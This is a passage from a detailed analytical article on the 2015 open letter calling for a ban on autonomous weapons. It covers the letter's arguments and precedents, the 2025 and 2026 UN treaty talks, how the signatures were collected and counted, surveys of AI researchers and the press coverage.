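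Arkin and the letter could both be right. One country's machines might spare civilians in its own wars while others used the same technology to kill many more people elsewhere. Choosing between research and a ban would require comparing the lives saved with the lives lost, and neither side offered an estimate of either.

### The reputation of the field and the earlier bans

The letter also makes an argument aimed at researchers. It compares them to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. Most AI researchers, it argues, do not want to build AI weapons or to see others "tarnish their field" by doing so. The signatories feared a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI.

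This gave researchers a reason to sign, but gives a defence minister very little reason to agree to a ban. It also left the signatories open to Siegel's harshest suggestion, that the letter was at worst publicity to win sympathy for the commercial AI that its backers led and funded. The signatories were at least frank about wanting to avoid a backlash, and a self-interested motive does not make the arms race argument wrong. The comparison with chemistry is less reassuring than it sounds, because Fritz Haber and a few colleagues were enough to start gas warfare in the First World War, whatever most chemists wanted.

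The letter's evidence that bans can work consists of four precedents, which differ a good deal in how well they fit.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent in form for a ban on autonomous weapons. States adopted it as a protocol to the CCW, and the protocol came into force in 1998. In The Conversation, Walsh quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calling it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield. Eye surgeons still use the underlying technology, yet no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers. In 2013 the arms director of Human Rights Watch told Worldcrunch that military leaders had seen prototypes and concluded that the world was better off without them. But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomy is likely to improve many kinds of weapon at once, so it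 will be much harder to give up.

The history of the 1868 ban is encouraging because Russia chose to give up a temporary lead. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. According to Russell, Russian diplomats saw that it could set off an arms race and called a meeting to prohibit it.

Biological weapons are the precedent closest to the letter's reasoning. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. President Nixon became convinced that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start negotiations for a treaty. Russell has this case in mind when he hopes that Washington and London will change their positions. But Nixon gave up weapons that the army could hardly use, because germs are slow and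 may infect the attacker's own side, whereas autonomous weapons are attractive because they are precise. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, so the letter's phrase "successfully prohibited" overstates the treaty's success.

**Chemical weapons** had killed on a large scale before states banned them, so the ban was not preemptive. It is still a useful model, because the treaty has inspectors and its rules have to work alongside a vast civilian industry, as rules for drones would. The treaty has made gas attacks rare but has not ended them. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, two years before the letter.

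The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in space is the letter's weakest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Only two countries could have put nuclear weapons in orbit at the time, and missiles on the ground already did the same job. The comparison is irrelevant to a cheap weapon that many countries can make.

The land mine treaty, Wallach's example, may be a better guide than any of these, though the letter doesn't mention it. Mines are cheap and common, and they kill without a human decision at the moment of the explosion. Most countries gave them up under the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

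### The forecasts and the treaty talks in 2026

The forecast of "years, not decades" has held up. A Turkish manufacturer with government links unveiled an autonomous attack drone in 2017. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that such drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. This case is only suggestive, because the quoted words leave open whether a person chose the targets. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) stated without qualification that countries were using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

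It is less clear how autonomous the cheap drones now in use are. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. Many drones have a pilot, however, and the letter expressly excluded piloted drones. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) states more cautiously that arms with minimal human oversight "may become common" on battlefields. Piloted and autonomous drones differ mostly in software, so an observer on the ground can seldom tell whether a person or a program picked the target. Even a drone with a supervisor may be autonomous in practice. Heyns warned in 2013 that a human who can override a machine may have neither the time nor the information to do so.

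Autonomous weapons have spread, but not quite as the letter predicted. Russell and Tegmark expected a major military power to set off the race. Turkey, a middling power, was among the first to show such a drone, and by 2022 more than a dozen nations were developing autonomous weapons, by Russell's count. The drones in Libya arrived despite a complete UN arms embargo, which supports the fear that such weapons would end up in civil wars. But they came from a state's industry, as Kalashnikovs did, so they are much weaker evidence for the prediction about terrorists and the black market.

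Diplomats have since adopted much of the letter's reasoning. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution that cited the risk of "an emerging arms race" and of proliferation to "non-State actors". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Support was about as broad in other years. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records 164 votes to 5 in the same committee in 2023, and the United Nations press service reports 166 to 3 in the full Assembly in December 2024, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The 2026 resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. None of these resolutions is binding. In the 2025 text, the committee asked the CCW to finish drafting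 the elements of an instrument, with a view to later negotiations.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 looked like the best chance yet for a treaty, though the CCW still worked by consensus. That September, FLI had co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporting states halfway through the conference. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase used in the 2015 letter.

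Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the draft text was cut back. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in brackets to mark them as still in dispute. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and ninety minutes later they had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as two more years of discussion.

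The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement that appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Tegmark called it "an empty agreement". Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but the wording supports the critics on this point, because "by consensus" lets Russia or the United States veto any outcome of the next two years.

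Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Russell predicted in 2022 that the matter would move to the General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, citing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as an example. The Assembly adopted that treaty in 1996 after it stalled in a body that worked by consensus. It has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

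## How the signatures were collected and the letter released in Buenos Aires

Tegmark wanted as many working AI researchers and roboticists as possible to sign, so that nobody could dismiss the letter as the work of "pacifist tree-huggers". ICRAC's earlier call for a ban had attracted hundreds of scientists, and he suspected FLI could attract more.

### Mailing lists and signature checks

Tegmark expected AI researchers' professional societies to be reluctant to share members' addresses for anything that might look political. By his own account, he instead collected researchers' names and institutions from documents online and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to find the researchers' email addresses. The job was easy because most researchers' addresses are on their university's website. Within 24 hours, and for $54, he had a mailing list of hundreds of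 AAAI Fellows, whom AAAI elects for their achievements in the field.

Walsh was one of those Fellows. He agreed to email the others and help lead the campaign, which fits his own account of how he joined. His help probably mattered a good deal, because AI researchers could more easily ignore a mass email about weapons from a physicist than one from a colleague. Mechanical Turk workers later compiled more lists for Walsh. Conn reports that FLI's Richard Mallah looked for signatories in person at a Berlin conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities).

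Anyone could sign on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and some people used false names. FLI volunteers went through the lists and removed entries such as Bill Clinton and Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films. FLI now confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or the person has publicly declared that they signed. FLI may not have done all of this in 2015. The checks are also better at detecting false names than at establishing whether people who claim to work in AI actually do.

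FLI seems to have been strict about whom it counted as a researcher. It kept one list for people working in AI or robotics and another for everyone else. An early copy of both lists on the website Portside has Musk, Wozniak and Tegmark himself among the "other endorsers". The philosopher Daniel Dennett is there too, although his entry mentions that he belonged to AAAI. FLI could easily have listed these people as researchers if it had wanted to inflate the count.

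### The release on 27 and 28 July

IJCAI was a good place to release the letter. Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) describes it as the main international gathering of AI researchers, held every two years since 1969. Hauert's *#IJCAI15 brings together leading researchers in AI* (2015) reports that more than a thousand of them came to Buenos Aires for the first IJCAI in South America, so many potential signatories were in one place. IJCAI's president, Francesca Rossi, signed the letter. The conference also streamed a daily press conference online, so it was already set up to deal with reporters.

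The date also suited the diplomatic calendar, because states would decide on 13 November whether to continue the Geneva talks. Before the presentation, Walsh explained in Motherboard's *Thousands of Scientists Say We Need a Global Ban on Autonomous Weapons* that he and his colleagues had spoken to people involved in the talks and concluded that it would help if diplomats saw general support from scientists "and not just humanitarian organisations".

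Press reports appeared a day before the official announcement. Huddleston (2015) wrote in the Fortune article *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* that FLI had released the letter on Monday 27 July. Fortune published the article at 2:07 p.m. Eastern time that day. Russell and Walsh presented the letter the next day at a press conference Walsh had organised.

Several sources give other dates. The radio programme Here & Now reported on 28 July that the signatories had shared the letter "yesterday" at IJCAI (NHPR, 2015), but only the online release had happened by then. In a post dated 29 July, Tegmark wrote that the press conference took place "today", probably because FLI published the post a day late.

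The date "9 February, 2016" on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) page for the letter is misleading, since the same page states that the letter was announced on 28 July. February 2016 is probably when FLI put the text on its present page. FLI had launched a new website in October 2015, and a copy of the letter that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots circulated gives an older web address for it.

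### How many people signed

The number of signatures grew quickly at first and then slowly for years. The table lists the counts in order, including one that the environmental website Ecohustler copied from FLI's page some time after November 2017. The January 2016 figures come from an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

| Date | Researchers | Other endorsers | Total | Researchers' share | Source |
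|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015, at the announcement | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | about 2,000 | about half | Elektor |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | over 12,700 | about 13% | Tegmark |
| Soon afterwards | 2,274 | 12,904 | 15,178 | 15.0% | Portside |
| Later in 2015 | 2,981 | 17,190 | 20,171 | 14.8% | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 | over 20,000 | about 15% | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
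| After November 2017 | 3,462 | 18,909 | 22,371 | 15.5% | Ecohustler |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | nearly 31,700 | about 15% | Russell |
| 2026 | – | – | 34,378 | – | Future of Life Institute |

When the letter was announced, about half the signatories were researchers, because the organisers had spent the previous weeks emailing researchers. Within about a day, the number of researchers grew by about 70% and the number of other endorsers more than tenfold. The publicity most likely explains the difference, including a tweet in which Musk asked anyone opposed to a military AI arms race to sign. The researchers' share then stayed near 15% for years.

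Most of the researchers signed early. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 2,800 AI experts within days, about 60% of the number Russell gave seven years later. The field grew greatly in those seven years, so the letter evidently attracted newcomers at a much lower rate, perhaps only because nobody was still emailing them about it.

### What the count shows about researchers' opinions

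The letter claims that "most AI researchers" have no interest in building AI weapons. No number of signatures could establish this without a count of the researchers who saw the letter and decided not to sign. Some of them will have disagreed, and others will have been busy, wary of petitions or worried about an employer. Opponents also had no rival letter to sign. The first mailing list was made up of eminent people, who are not a random sample of the field.

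For their survey *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers between January 2020 and February 2024. Russell's 4,667 signatories equal less than 3% of that number. This rough comparison understates the letter's support, because the field was much smaller in 2015 and the 165,226 include scientists from other disciplines who merely used AI. Even so, it shows that a very successful petition is still far from a vote of the whole field.

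The count does establish that support for a ban went well beyond a few activists. Walsh had wanted to show diplomats that scientists supported the cause, and several thousand names, many of them well known in the field, were enough to do that.

Surveys are a better guide to what researchers think, though none is conclusive. The most relevant, conducted in 2019, covered 524 people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military projects, particularly logistics software. This supports the letter's claim about the profession fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since someone can refuse to build a weapon and still doubt that a ban would work.

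In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals in the United States about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and fewer than a quarter negative. The most common reasons for reluctance were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and fear of causing harm. These results don't contradict the 2019 survey, because much of what the Pentagon funds is not a weapon. The letter also allows for military uses of AI that make battlefields safer, so the signatures don't show that AI researchers reject all military work.

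The newest large survey is by O'Donovan and colleagues, who published it in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. They asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI research. Respondents strongly favoured health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Two-thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which is close to the spirit of the letter.

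However, hardly any survey respondents named an arms race as their biggest worry about AI. Only 0.2% of the answers concerned international competition or conflict. Weapons had no separate category, so some people who feared them may be among the 10.6% who named malicious use. One answer in that group mentions "armed forces".

The sample is also a reason for some caution. The researchers invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, or about 4%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey. They expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. Petitions have the same problem more severely because, unlike surveys, they don't record the answers of people who disagree.

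### Who signed

Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories, including those of AAAI, IJCAI, the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE, and ECCAI, which represents Europe's national AI societies. Six were past presidents of AAAI: Nils Nilsson, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Eric Horvitz, Martha Pollack and Henry Kautz. Russell later wrote that the signatories included "almost the entire leadership of the field", a claim that is hard to check but understandable given the names on the list.

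People from competing companies also signed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed with 21 of his engineers and scientists. Other signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; Peter Norvig, a research director at Google; Horvitz, who led Microsoft Research; and Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto. These people could hire researchers and had some say in what they worked on. But they signed as individuals, and their signatures did not commit Google or Microsoft to refusing any contract.

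### The press coverage

Tegmark had sought signatures from working researchers, but journalists mostly led with famous people from the other list of signatories. Fortune named Musk in its headline. Here & Now introduced the letter as the work of Musk and Hawking, who had "joined with hundreds of scientists and other concerned citizens". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots remarked on how much attention the media had given to Musk, Wozniak, Hawking, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky, all of them men. It named ten women who had signed, including Grosz, Pollack and Rossi.

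Film robots were the other common theme. NPR presenter Audie Cornish began with the familiar story of a machine that turns on its maker, according to WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015). She used it well, as a contrast with the "much more likely problem" of an arms race, then asked Russell how these weapons differ from drones. AFP was less careful in *No sci-fi joke* (2015), which compares the weapons to Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator and attributes the letter to "around 1,000 technology chiefs", although most of the thousand were researchers.

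AFP also quoted Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, who thought the worries could be overstated. He said Hawking believed that a robot apocalypse was approaching and that AI would end up competing with human intelligence, when in fact "we are far from making killer military robots". His comment about Hawking concerns Hawking's other warnings about AI, not the letter, but his claim about military robots does contradict the letter's forecast. Rodriguez may have had something more capable in mind than an armed quadcopter, but AFP's article includes a photograph of a South Korean sentry robot pointing a machine gun at a mock intruder in 2006.

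The second moderate voice in AFP's article was Walsh, who had pointed out that any technology can be used for good or evil. This was an odd choice because he was one of the two people presenting the letter, a fact the article does not mention.

In interviews, the organisers made points that the letter left out. Tegmark told Motherboard that drones would let an attacker remain anonymous. Walsh objected on moral grounds to making war seem cleaner, and Motherboard printed his words under the headline: "Warfare is a bloody, horrific, painful thing and it should always be so." Russell had decided not to rely on this kind of moral appeal in Geneva.

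The famous names brought the letter a very large audience. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 1,800 articles, though this probably includes many reprints of reports from agencies such as AFP. Russell was particularly pleased with the Financial Times, which supported a ban and described autonomous weapons as "a nightmare the world has no cause to invent". He called the paper "not exactly the peaceniks' house journal". The New Yorker put a line from the letter first in its list of the ten best technology quotations of 2015.

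After the conference, in October 2015, Walsh joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York, where the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting. He attracted more media coverage, especially in Australia. According to the Future of Life Institute, he also helped to organise the 2017 letter from company heads.

Russell came to see the Terminator pictures as an obstacle because they suggested that autonomous weapons were science fiction and that the danger was a computer that becomes conscious and starts to hate people. In 2017, with funding from FLI, he and a group of filmmakers produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny quadcopters carry out selective mass killings. Millions of people watched it, and Russell noticed that news articles about autonomous weapons gradually began to use stills from the film instead of Terminators.
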